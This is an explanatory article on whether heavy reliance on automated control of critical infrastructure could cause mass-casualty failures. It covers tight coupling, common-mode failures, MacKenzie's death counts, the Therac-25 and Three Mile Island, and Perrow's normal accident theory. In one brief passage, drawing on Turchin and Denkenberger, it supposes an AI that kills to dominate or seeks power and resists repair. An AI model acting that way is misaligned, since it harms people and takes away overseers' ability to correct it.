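# Over-automated societies and mass-casualty failures of automated control

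## What is the claim, and what does it depend on?

In automated control, sensors measure a process, a controller determines the response and actuators carry it out, without a person approving each step. Automated control balances electricity supply against demand, holds pressure in water mains, spaces trains along a line and keeps hospital ventilators at their settings. Electricity, water, communications, transport and health care are critical infrastructure, meaning services a society cannot go without for long. Automated control now does much of the routine work in all of them.

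Some writers on technology and risk argue that if a society relies heavily enough on automated control, a fault could spread through services that people can no longer run by hand and kill a very large number of people before anyone understands it. The argument is more than a century old and has no standard version. It combines claims about engineering, human skill and politics, and some are better supported than others.

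### A pump, a tank and a trip

A town's water tank is about the simplest case of automated control. A float measures the water level, which falls as households draw water. A controller starts a pump when the level drops below a lower mark and stops it when the level reaches an upper mark. This loop runs day and night, and an operator may visit once a week.

Most installations also contain automation that protects the equipment. If the pump's motor draws too much current and begins to overheat, a relay cuts the power, which engineers call a trip. The trip saves a motor that might take weeks to replace, but it also stops the water. An idle pump is in a safe state, meaning that it can stay idle without being damaged, but the town will run out of water if the pump is still idle when the tank empties.

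Two parts of a system are tightly coupled when there is so little slack between them that a change in one affects the other before anyone can intervene. If a water pump fills a tank that holds a day's supply, the operator has a day to notice that the pump has stopped. Without the tank, pressure at the taps drops almost at once, so the pump and the taps are tightly coupled. Electric grids are tightly coupled because generation has to match consumption from second to second.

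Suppose the control panel burns out and a new one takes three days to arrive. If staff can start and stop the pump by hand for three days, the town has manual fallback and loses only convenience. If the pump has no hand switch, or the utility has forty such stations and two technicians, the town is over-automated, meaning that it depends on automated control for an essential service that people could not run by hand for as long as the repair would take. A utility can test for this by comparing how long its staff could run the service by hand with the repair time. It can therefore become over-automated by losing staff, or because spare parts take longer to arrive, without installing any new automation.

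### Five steps

Applied to a whole society, the claim breaks into five steps.

1. Essential services come to depend on automated control.
2. Tight coupling lets faults outrun people.
3. Manual fallback decays.
4. Failures therefore arrive as sudden, large events and not as a slow decline.
5. Societies do not correct the design in time.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, claim that power generation, transport and food production could once continue without computers, but that as computerisation proceeds, switching the computers off will leave people without food, heating and medication. They do not survey any industry to show this. Testing the claim would mean deliberately switching off the control system, plant by plant, and recording what people can still run.

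Helbing (2013) makes the fullest general argument about speed in *Globally networked risks and how to respond*. He argues that in strongly coupled systems one event triggers others, and the changes can come faster than people can react or even learn how the system behaves. For any given service, this depends on whether an operator has enough time between the first fault and the loss of service to diagnose the problem and act.

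An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, uses the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009 as an example of skill decay. The flight recordings show that the pilots did not understand what their aircraft was doing. The article argues that when automation handles most situations, people get out of practice for the few its designers did not foresee. This is plausible, but one crash cannot show that skills decayed. That would require comparing the same skills before and after people stop using them.

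The word "therefore" in the fourth step carries a good deal of weight. Automatic correction hides small disturbances, so a service can look steady while its margins shrink. Helbing adds a statistical argument. Let X be the size of a failure. In many networks where failures spread, the chance of exceeding a size x falls off roughly as a power of x:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

Very large events are then much more common than under the bell curve that engineers often assume. If α is between 1 and 2, the distribution has an average but no finite standard deviation. If α is between 0 and 1, it has no finite average either, and past losses are not a stable guide to future ones. The mathematics is sound, but it describes idealised networks, and a real network has a finite number of customers, which limits how large an event can be. The mathematics also isn't specific to automation. Helbing's most vivid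 example, a crowd crush, involves no machines, only small pushes that add up once people stand too close together. Someone who blames automated control still has to show that it moves real services towards this kind of distribution.

Whether societies correct the design depends partly on how suddenly failures come. If small failures are frequent, engineers can learn from them and fix the design before a large one. If automation suppresses the small failures and leaves only rare large ones, the first clear evidence of a flaw may be a catastrophe. The case for pessimism about learning is therefore weak unless failures are sudden.

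The claim needs all five steps to hold, so modest doubts about each make the whole much less likely. For illustration, if each step has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole claim has about a 33 per cent chance. Some harm is still possible if a step fails. For example, where manual fallback survives, a blackout may still happen but last hours instead of weeks.

### Cascades and common-mode failures

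Many parts can fail together in two ways. One is a cascade, in which each failure causes the next. For example, the float in the town's tank sticks, so the pump keeps running and the tank overflows. The water floods the switchboard, which shorts out and disables the standby pump. Apollo 13 suffered a real cascade. *Brittle Power* (Lovins and Lovins, 1982) recounts that improper testing had burned out a 29-cent switch, that failures spread from there, and that the crew barely got home.

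In a common-mode failure, several components fail at once because they share a flaw or a condition, and none of them causes the others to fail. Suppose the town responds to the flood by fitting three floats of the same make. Lovins and Lovins list an incident of this kind from American nuclear power stations, in which the floats leaked, filled and sank in the same way. They all gave the same wrong reading, and their agreement looked like confirmation.

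A worse case occurred at the Oak Ridge Research Reactor in 1969, when all three channels of the system that removed heat from the core after shutdown were out of action for several hours. The channels were identical and meant to back each other up, but each contained the same seven errors of design, installation and operation. The system would have worked if any one of the twenty-one errors had been absent. The less reliable back-up that the three channels had replaced happened to still be in place, and it saved the core. The review afterwards concluded that standard methods of reliability analysis would not have revealed the problem.

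These mechanisms need different remedies. Cutting links between parts can halt a cascade, but it doesn't help when all the floats leak. Adding a fourth identical float wouldn't help either, though a different kind of instrument might. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents deals mainly with unforeseen interactions between failures, whereas the AI researcher Paul Christiano's "correlated automation failure" means many automated systems going wrong together, which can happen without one system disturbing another.

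### Hundreds, thousands, millions

"Mass casualties" has no standard threshold. Thousands of deaths from one event is a reasonable minimum, because below that the claim adds little to what ordinary industrial safety already covers.

A failure of automation in one vehicle or plant can kill hundreds of people, but the toll is limited by how many are aboard or nearby. To kill thousands, an infrastructure failure generally has to cut off a service to a city or region for long enough that people die from heat, cold, unsafe water or lack of medical treatment. Killing millions would require either weapons or an outage that covers whole countries and lasts until food runs short and the means of repair also fail.

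Evidence for one of these scales is not evidence for the next. An air crash doesn't show whether a city can get through a week without electricity. A blackout that killed thousands would settle that question for one city in one season, but it would leave open whether engineers could restart the grid, and the larger toll depends on that.

Writers on the subject often pass over these gaps. Turchin and Denkenberger go in one sentence from large-scale infrastructure failure to the collapse of technological civilisation and famine. They are more careful about computer viruses equipped with narrow AI (software competent at one kind of task), judging that such a virus would not threaten extinction if it struck only one domain. Lovins and Lovins mention the mathematician Roberto Vacca, who thought that poorly understood interactions might bring down industrial society. They add that their own case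 does not require going so far, and this restraint seems right.

### Accidents and other catastrophes

The claim concerns accidents, in which no person or machine intends the harm. Turchin and Denkenberger classify AI catastrophes partly by whose agency causes them. They place accidents in critical infrastructure under human error, separate from deliberate attacks, an AI that kills to dominate, and a slow decline of the human role.

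Attack is the hardest of these to keep separate, because so much of the literature on fragile infrastructure is about attackers. *Brittle Power* opens by asserting that a few people could probably black out most of the United States. If that is true, it shows how much damage the network permits. But saboteurs choose their targets and timing and can strike several points at once, so it does not show how often chance would produce the same combination of failures. Attacks do provide some evidence about accidents when the damage spreads beyond what the attacker planned.

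An AI system that seeks power is also a different problem because, unlike a broken controller, it might resist repair. A gradual loss of human influence is different too, because the claim is about sudden failures. Turchin and Denkenberger, for example, imagine people becoming something like an endangered species over roughly a hundred years, with no single event marking the change.

### From Forster to *Brittle Power*

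Most of the argument appears first in fiction. In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. The authorities abolish the respirators that allow visits to the surface, and hardly anyone objects. No one alive understands the Machine as a whole. Then small faults appear, such as a sighing noise in the music and stinking bath water. People complain, then stop noticing. The repair committee eventually admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. When the communication system fails everywhere at once, people crowd into the tunnels, some shouting for respirators.

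E. M. Forster's contribution was to connect dependence on machines with the loss of any fallback, and to see that repair might depend on the machine that needs repairing. The final breakdown in his story comes without warning, but it follows a long run of faults that everybody could see and had learnt to put up with, so the catastrophe is less sudden than readers tend to remember. At the end, a character declares that humanity has learnt its lesson, but the only people left to apply it are outcasts living on the surface.

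Forster's Machine decays slowly. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, added speed to the argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may understand what a fast machine is doing only long after it has done it, so that their criticism, though possible in theory, comes too late to matter. An off switch does not solve this, because an operator may be able to stop a machine but not know that it is time to. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. He also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom, like the town's pump with no upper mark, keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns.

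Wiener had little evidence, chiefly a draughts program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave*, applies a related warning Wiener gave in 1950 to present-day AI agents: the danger lies in a system that can't detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that dependence in a technological society runs mostly one way, towards a centre that controls the whole, and he objected to cheerful talk of interdependence. A household depends on the electricity company, but the company would scarcely be affected by losing one household. He borrowed the medical term "apraxia", the inability to make coordinated movements, for the condition in which one important link fails and the entire system stops or falls into chaos.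 He credited the economist Thorstein Veblen with the earlier insight that the more closely a system's parts interlock, the less disturbance it can tolerate. Winner's examples are the 1965 blackout in the eastern United States and the 1973 energy crisis, which was caused deliberately. He did not count deaths in either.

Winner's more original inference from the fear of breakdown was that if stopping is unthinkable, keeping every system running becomes a moral duty, and any outsider who wants to change one looks like a vandal. The dependence a design creates therefore protects that design from change. In the book's closing chapter, Winner proposed a modest remedy, "epistemological luddism", which means unplugging a system for a while to learn from its absence. He restated the idea decades later in an interview that Nordmann quotes.

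Amory and Hunter Lovins supplied engineering detail in *Brittle Power*, which grew out of a study that the Pentagon's civil defence agency commissioned in 1979. The book described an American energy system "prone to sudden, massive failures with catastrophic consequences". In their account, engineers and officials had created this system unintentionally, by adding and connecting one installation after another without asking how vulnerable the whole was becoming. The book also distinguished reliability from resilience, arguing that measures that protect a system against the failures its engineers expect can leave it less able to survive unexpected ones. However, the book is about energy, and much of it concerns sabotage, so it supports the claim about accidents only in places.

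When the book was reissued, Lovins and Lovins (2001), in *Preface to the 2001 Edition of Brittle Power*, reported that little had changed in twenty years, and that little of the change was for the better. The officials who had understood the problem in the early 1980s had apparently left policymaking, and the institutional memory had gone with them. This is Lovins and Lovins's own judgment of how their warning was received, not a measurement. The United States also had no energy failure that killed thousands of people at once during those two decades, and a policymaker in 2001 could have cited that record as a reason to leave things alone.

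## How many people have failures of automation killed so far?

In the best-known count of deaths from automation, *Computer-related accidental death* (1994), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie estimated that about 1,100 people, plus or minus 1,000, had died worldwide by the end of 1992. The best-documented accidents since then killed perhaps 1,400 more. No single event in either group killed more than 300 people.

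### MacKenzie's count

MacKenzie's count of "computer-related accidental deaths" depends on how he defined each word. "Accidental" excludes deliberate killing but includes the deaths of people whom nobody meant to hit with a weapon, so his total includes military accidents. "Computer" means a programmable digital machine, which excludes floats, relays and mechanical governors, although these are automated control too. "Related" is the hardest to define, because most fatal accidents have several causes and the computer may be a minor one.

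Two air crashes show how much the total depends on how deaths are attributed. In 1997 a Korean airliner flew into a hill on Guam. The trade magazine Baseline lists 225 dead in a table of deaths linked to software, and says a software problem had hobbled a radar that could have prevented the crash. American investigators put the crew's handling of the approach first, and found that officials had deliberately restricted the radar's altitude warning to stop nuisance alarms. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia, killing 159 people, and a jury later assigned 17 per cent of the responsibility to a supplier of its navigation system. The Cali crash adds 159 deaths to the total if all of them are counted, or 27 if only the supplier's share is.

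MacKenzie drew heavily on reports that the computer scientist Peter Neumann had been collecting for years. Neumann's *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (2015) still lists such cases, mostly in one line each, and marks loss of life with an exclamation mark. He warns that some cases need further study and that a few are of doubtful authenticity. Such a list also depends on what people report, and the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) points out that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest. The list may therefore miss deaths that attract less interest than an airliner crash, such as that of a factory worker crushed by a robot.

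MacKenzie's margin of error is nearly as large as his estimate, partly because a few airliner disasters make up most of the total. Leaving out one of them can lower the total by a quarter, and unreported industrial deaths could raise it by an unknown amount.

He traced more than 90 per cent of the deaths to the interaction between people and computers, about 4 per cent to physical faults such as electromagnetic interference, and about 3 per cent to software errors. The largest category includes confusing displays, poor procedures and badly run organisations as well as individual mistakes, so operators were not necessarily to blame. Software errors caused about thirty deaths, twenty-eight of them in one military accident, so there is little reason to expect the 3 per cent share to hold.

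Still, the breakdown does not fit well with what worried officials at the time. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that in 1986 an advisory council to the British Cabinet Office called for mathematical proof of any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it would have done little to prevent accidents in which a pilot misread a display or the specification itself was wrong.

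### Later attempts

Nobody seems to have repeated the count using MacKenzie's method. *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* (Ko, Dosono and Duriseti, 2014) is the closest later survey. It collected 386,381 news articles from 1980 to 2012 that contained the word "glitch", grouped them into 58,577 stories, and analysed a sample of 6,705, of which 3,977 concerned software. About once a month, a story reported that a software problem had killed or injured someone or threatened their access to food or shelter. Such stories were becoming more common, mainly because of transport and government software. The survey records whether anyone died but not how many, and it relies on journalists to identify the cause.

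Official data are not much better. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, complained that no government agency had the job of recording fatal accidents related to software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did record 30,000 deaths from failures of medical devices over about twenty years, and separate studies attributed some 8 per cent of device recalls to software. These figures do not imply that software caused 8 per cent of the deaths, or 2,400, because a recalled device may have hurt nobody. Jackson also reports that perhaps one device failure in forty reaches the FDA.

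The largest error in the total could come from hospitals. A Gresham College lecture (2018) cites a study estimating that preventable events contribute to 440,000 patient deaths a year in the United States. That estimate is high; an older, much-quoted one from the Institute of Medicine is a tenth as large. Nobody has measured what share of these deaths computers contribute to, but even 1 per cent of the higher figure would be 4,400 American deaths a year, four times MacKenzie's total for the whole world up to 1992. These deaths would happen one at a time across thousands of hospitals, so they would be a serious problem, but a different kind from a sudden catastrophe.

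### A wrong command: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat a patient with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it needed an electron beam about a hundred times stronger, with a target and a filter between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose.

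Atomic Energy of Canada Limited relied on software to prevent overdoses from its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, and left out many of the independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that earlier models had. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the eleven machines in use gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

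*Medical Devices*, a later account based on their work, describes a radiation overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, corrected it to "e" for electrons and pressed return quickly through the other settings. Several tasks in the software shared the same memory without proper coordination, so a fast correction could change some settings but not others. The screen showed that everything matched. When she started the beam, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received much less than the prescribed dose. Such stoppages were routine, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second burst hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor did not work. Later simulations suggested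 that the patient, who died five months later, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The machine went back into service, and in April it overdosed another patient. An earlier safety analysis by the machine's designers had left out software errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10^(−11), without explaining where the number came from.

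There was no official investigation of the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson and Turner warn against naming a single cause, and the older Therac-20 is evidence for their view. Its software had related flaws, but its hardware interlocks still worked and nobody was hurt. Sources disagree on the number of deaths even in this case. MacKenzie attributed two deaths to the Therac-25, while Jackson (2005), in the conference talk *dependable software*, gives more than three. For a similar accident in Panama in 2001, involving software that planned radiation treatment, Baseline lists five deaths and Jackson lists twenty.

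### Protection that failed silently

Railway signalling keeps trains apart by detecting which sections of track are occupied. When detection fails safely, the system treats an empty section as occupied and trains stop unnecessarily. In two collisions, it failed dangerously and treated an occupied section as empty.

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The control system detects a train when its wheels short out the electrical current passing through a section of track. In this section a stray signal inside ageing equipment had imitated the normal current, so the system did not detect the stationary train and signalled the following train to proceed. The driver applied the emergency brake when the other train came into view, but too late to prevent the collision. The National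 Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, named the failure of the track circuit as the probable cause. It also named the transit authority's failure to routinely use a test that its engineers had developed after a similar fault in 2005.

A train collision near Wenzhou, China, killed 40 people on 23 July 2011. Lightning damaged signalling equipment beside a high-speed line, and the control unit kept reporting the section ahead as clear, based on the last information it had received before the damage. One train had stopped in that section because its on-board protection reacted to the faulty track signals. Another entered at speed on a green signal. The government's inquiry found serious design flaws in the control unit, but also blamed the officials who approved the equipment and the railway staff who handled the emergency badly.

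Investigators identified automated control as a major factor in these two accidents, but the deaths were limited to people aboard two trains.

### Pilots and autopilots

The deadliest civil accident in this group happened at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. *London Ambulance Disaster*, a Stanford University web page on computing failures, reports that 264 of the 271 people on board China Airlines Flight 140 died. As the Airbus A300 approached the runway, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which makes an aircraft climb away from a landing. The crew tried to continue the approach by pushing the control column forward, but in that mode pushing did not disconnect the autopilot, which adjusted the tail to raise the nose. The two inputs nearly cancelled out for a while, leaving the aircraft badly out of trim. When the captain gave up the landing, the nose rose steeply and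 the aircraft stalled.

Japanese investigators listed many crew errors but also criticised the autopilot's design. Airbus had already offered a modification that would have let the pilots disconnect the autopilot by pushing on the control column, but China Airlines had not yet installed the modification on this aircraft.

Air Inter Flight 148 hit a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the same dial on their Airbus A320 could also set a rate of descent, and in that mode "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, several times steeper than they intended. French investigators could not prove this. An automatic warning that the ground was close might have saved them, but the aircraft had no device to give one.

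A landing at Warsaw in 1993 shows why it is hard to separate software error from other causes. Another A320 touched down on a wet runway and slid with its wheels barely turning. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning, as a sign that the aircraft was on the ground, so the pilots could not use it to slow down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Jackson's 2009 article, which gives a simplified account, points out that the software met its requirement. The engineers had required the wheels to be turning when they should have required the aircraft to be on the ground.

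### Reservoirs, turbines and gas mains

The Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri resembled the town tank with its float and pump, on a much larger scale. Pumps filled it at night, and the water generated electricity by day. By December 2005 the pipes holding its water-level sensors had come loose, so the sensors gave readings that were too low. Engineers had set the back-up probes, meant to stop the pumps in an emergency, higher than the lowest part of the wall. The pumps kept running, the reservoir overflowed, and the water washed away part of the embankment. About five million cubic metres poured down the valley in less than half an hour. The flood swept away the home of a park superintendent, whose family of five survived. A campsite in its path was empty because it was winter. Investigators blamed the instruments, the company that had put off repairing them, and a design with no spillway to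 carry off excess water.

Automation played a smaller part at the Sayano-Shushenskaya dam in Siberia in August 2009. The bolts holding down the cover of one turbine broke, and water threw the turbine out of its pit and flooded the hall, where most of the 75 victims died. The Russian inquiry found metal fatigue and poor maintenance. An automatic regulator had been varying the turbine's output to balance the grid, repeatedly taking it through a range in which it vibrated badly. The flood also cut power to the equipment that should have closed the water intakes, so workers climbed to the top of the dam and closed them by hand.

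In September 2018, gas fires and explosions in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, killed one person, injured more than twenty and damaged 131 buildings. A crew had connected customers to a new gas main and shut off the old one, but the sensing lines, which measured pressure, still ran to the old pipe. As its pressure fell, the regulators opened further to raise it and sent high-pressure gas into homes. The back-up regulator took its reading from the same pipe and opened too, a common-mode failure. The regulators responded correctly to the pressure they measured, and no computer error was involved. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the gas company's weak engineering management, which had planned the work without considering the sensing lines.

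### Larger disasters with little automation

The worst industrial accidents have death tolls of a different order of magnitude. In December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, causing a reaction that released poisonous gas over the city. Indian authorities have recorded more than 5,000 deaths, and other estimates exceed 15,000. The plant's refrigeration had been off for months, the flare that should have burned escaping gas was disconnected, and workers often detected leaks by irritation in their eyes. A working automatic shutdown or alarm would probably have made the disaster smaller.

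The Banqiao dam in China failed in August 1975 after a typhoon brought more rain than its designers had allowed for. Dozens of other dams in the region also failed, some because of water released from dams upstream. About 26,000 people drowned, according to Chinese figures. Estimates that include deaths from the hunger and disease that followed are as high as 171,000 or more.

These disasters all involved a large store of poison or water near many people. Automated control can release such a store, as it did at Taum Sauk, but almost nobody was at home in that valley. The record therefore doesn't support the idea that automation has been the main source of mass casualties from technology. It also doesn't rule out a future disaster in which an automated controller releases a store of poison, as human neglect did at Bhopal.

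### Lives saved

A tally of deaths is misleading without an estimate of how many people would have died had automation not spread. Commercial flying has the longest data series. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers' risk of death was about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977 and about one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. The risk fell nearly fortyfold over decades in which autopilots, computerised flight controls and automatic warnings became standard. The 2018 to 2022 figure includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after an automatic system repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

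Automation does not deserve all the credit. Engines became more reliable, weather forecasts improved, and airlines changed how they trained crews. But it does not need much of the credit to outweigh the deaths. With 4.5 billion boardings a year, the older risk would mean almost 13,000 deaths annually and the newer one about 330. If automation accounts for a tenth of the difference, it saves more people each year than MacKenzie counted over the whole period up to 1992. (Fewer people would fly at the older risk, so the true saving is smaller, though probably not by enough to change the comparison.)

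The evidence on driverless cars is newer and thinner. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles driven by cars from the American company Waymo with no one at the wheel. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, though the underlying crash reports are public. The result for serious injuries rests on few events and has a wide margin of error. The distance is too short to say much about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average human drivers might well have driven that far without killing anyone.

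A rate per mile or per flight also doesn't measure the risk of many vehicles failing at once. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but a fleet of driverless cars shares its software, so a faulty update could affect thousands of cars in the same hour. Crash rates from before the update would not reveal that risk.

### Can the record say anything about a much larger event?

About half a dozen accidents in which automation had some part, all involving airliners, have killed more than 200 people each. An event a hundred times larger would kill more than 20,000. Suppose that the sizes of such accidents followed the power law that Helbing described for failures in networks. The expected number of the larger events so far would then be

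6 × 100^(−α)

With α = 2, this is 0.0006. With α = 1 it is 0.06, and with α = 0.5 it is 0.6. In each case the most likely number of such events by now is zero, so the absence of one is compatible with both a negligible risk and one that ought to alarm people. Similarly, if the chance had been one per cent every year for the past forty years, the odds would still be about two to one that none had happened.

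The record of air crashes is good evidence of how automated control goes wrong: sensors give false readings, back-ups share a flaw, and crews misunderstand what mode a machine is in. But it is poor evidence of how many people would die if a city went without power for a fortnight, because the number of people aboard or nearby limits the deaths from a crash, and no such limit applies to a power or water failure.

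Counts like MacKenzie's depend on someone connecting a particular death with a particular failure, so they would also miss many of those people. Baseline lists three deaths from the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Someone who climbed the stairs that week because the lift had stopped, and whose heart then failed in a hot flat, would be unlikely to appear in such a list.

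Jackson argued in his 2005 talk that software makes accidents rarer but more severe. His example is a hospital database failure in which nobody was hurt. After a serious chemotherapy accident, the hospital had changed its pharmacy software to check doses. Later the software reported damage to its database, and an engineer restored the database from the latest back-up, which turned out to be incomplete. By the next evening nurses were noticing drugs that no doctor had ordered. The printed medication records matched the deliveries because both came from the same corrupted database. On Saturday morning staff sent all the medicines back, faxed the previous day's printouts to the pharmacy, and filled in the gaps from doctors' handwritten notes. The system was running again by the end of the day.

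Jackson cites no series of accidents showing that severity has risen, and in aviation the evidence hardly supports him. The pharmacy failure does show how a single fault can threaten patients throughout a hospital at once. It ended without injuries because enough paper remained to rebuild the records. MacKenzie thought that belief in a computer's safety could itself make the computer dangerous, since people who trust a system take fewer precautions. If he was right, the good record so far is partly due to people who distrusted their computers and kept printouts.

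## Why would complex, tightly coupled systems fail in unforeseen ways?

Engineers expect parts to fail and add back-ups, relief valves and alarms, so most failures do little harm. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents anyway. Small failures can combine in ways nobody planned for, and each added safeguard is another part that can contribute to such a combination. His argument is the main theoretical reason to expect sudden failures in heavily automated services, but other researchers have disputed nearly every part of it.

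### Complexity and coupling

Perrow classified systems by how their parts interact and by how tightly they are coupled. In a linear system, one part affects the next in an order that is easy to follow. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee or operators cannot see. This tends to happen when one component does several jobs, or when operators have to infer the system's state from indirect readings. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopaedia entry on the theory, Perrow gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. This saves fuel, but it also lets a fault spread between stages that are otherwise largely separate.

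In Perrow's account, a tightly coupled process has little slack, a fixed order of steps, only one method that works, and no back-ups except those that the designers thought of in advance. In a loosely coupled process, people can wait, change the order or improvise.

Combining the two dimensions gives four kinds of system:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dam | Nuclear power station |
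| **Loosely coupled** | Post office | University |

When a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. Universities often face unexpected problems, but a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a nuclear power station, the operators may not understand what is happening and may have no time to respond.

Perrow calls an accident "normal" if it comes from an unforeseen interaction of failures in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. "Normal" here means that such accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are common. Component-failure accidents, in which a part fails and the consequences follow a predictable path, are far more frequent, and he considers them preventable. He attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes. He classifies dams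 as linear systems, so the Banqiao disaster would not count as a normal accident. The theory therefore does not explain the deadliest industrial accidents on record.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which normally holds some steam above the water, keeps the pressure of the reactor's water steady.

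At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, thought a faulty valve had probably caused this by letting water into the equipment that purifies the feedwater. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but the core kept producing heat because its radioactive material was still decaying. Emergency feedwater should have carried the heat away, but staff had closed two of its valves for a routine test and forgotten to reopen them. Without feedwater, steam generators of this design could boil dry in two or three minutes.

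Pressure in the reactor's loop rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, as intended. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that it had closed. The utility had added the light after an earlier failure of the same valve, and had saved money by wiring it to show the command sent to the valve rather than its actual position.

As water escaped, emergency injection pumps started automatically to replace it. The operators had no instrument that showed the water level in the core, so they judged it by the level in the pressuriser, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. That level was high because steam forming in the core was pushing water into the pressuriser. The operators had been trained never to let it fill completely, which could damage the plant, so they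 cut back the injection. When steam mixing with the water made the main coolant pumps vibrate, the operators shut those down too, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, and about half the core melted.

The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. So many alarms sounded that operators turned some off, and at one point the computer's printout ran an hour and a half behind events. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that prevented a complete meltdown. The NRC reports that the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

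Perrow counts four failures: the feedwater fault, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but the combination produced readings that did not match any accident they had trained for.

However, the automation started the injection pumps, and the operators overrode it. The official narrative, reproduced in Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, concludes that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if they had left the pumps running. The accident is better evidence that people can misread a complex plant than that automatic control makes a plant dangerous.

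### What "inevitable" means

Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable is about many systems over a long time. Suppose a certain type of system has one serious accident in every 10,000 system-years. A single system that runs for 50 years then has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident. But 1,000 such systems accumulate 50,000 system-years, so the expected number of accidents is 5. If the accidents are independent and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one is

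1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−5) ≈ 99.3 per cent

The same calculation would work for ladders, so it doesn't depend on complexity or tight coupling. Perrow gives a reason to think that better management cannot bring the rate down to zero in systems that have both.

The calculation also leaves out the size of the accident. At least one serious accident is almost certain, but the chance of a disaster that kills thousands of people depends on what share of serious accidents are that large. If the share is one in twenty, the expected number of such disasters is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is about 22 per cent. If the share is one in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5 per cent.

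Perrow's evidence suggests that few potentially catastrophic failures at chemical plants become catastrophes. After the Bhopal disaster, the US government counted 17 releases in the country over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None became a catastrophe, because such a disaster also requires the right wind, people living nearby and no warning. In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England, but it was a Saturday, so few workers were there and many townspeople were away shopping. Perrow concluded that killing hundreds or thousands of people at once is hard. His conclusion is less reassuring for power and water failures, because the harm they cause does not depend on the wind.

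Perrow's early forecasts were gloomier. In 1981 he expected about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States within five years, and thought the country had five or ten years of grace before it learnt how much risk it would tolerate. The first forecast can't be checked because "near accident" is too vague. But the NRC still describes Three Mile Island as the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant, which suggests that Perrow overestimated the danger or that the changes made after 1979 reduced it.

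### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

Perrow doubted that better organisation could prevent such failures, because complexity and tight coupling seem to need opposite arrangements. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so someone at the centre has to give orders. But when a system is also complex, only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of odd symptoms, so they need the freedom to act. He thought an organisation would struggle to do both.

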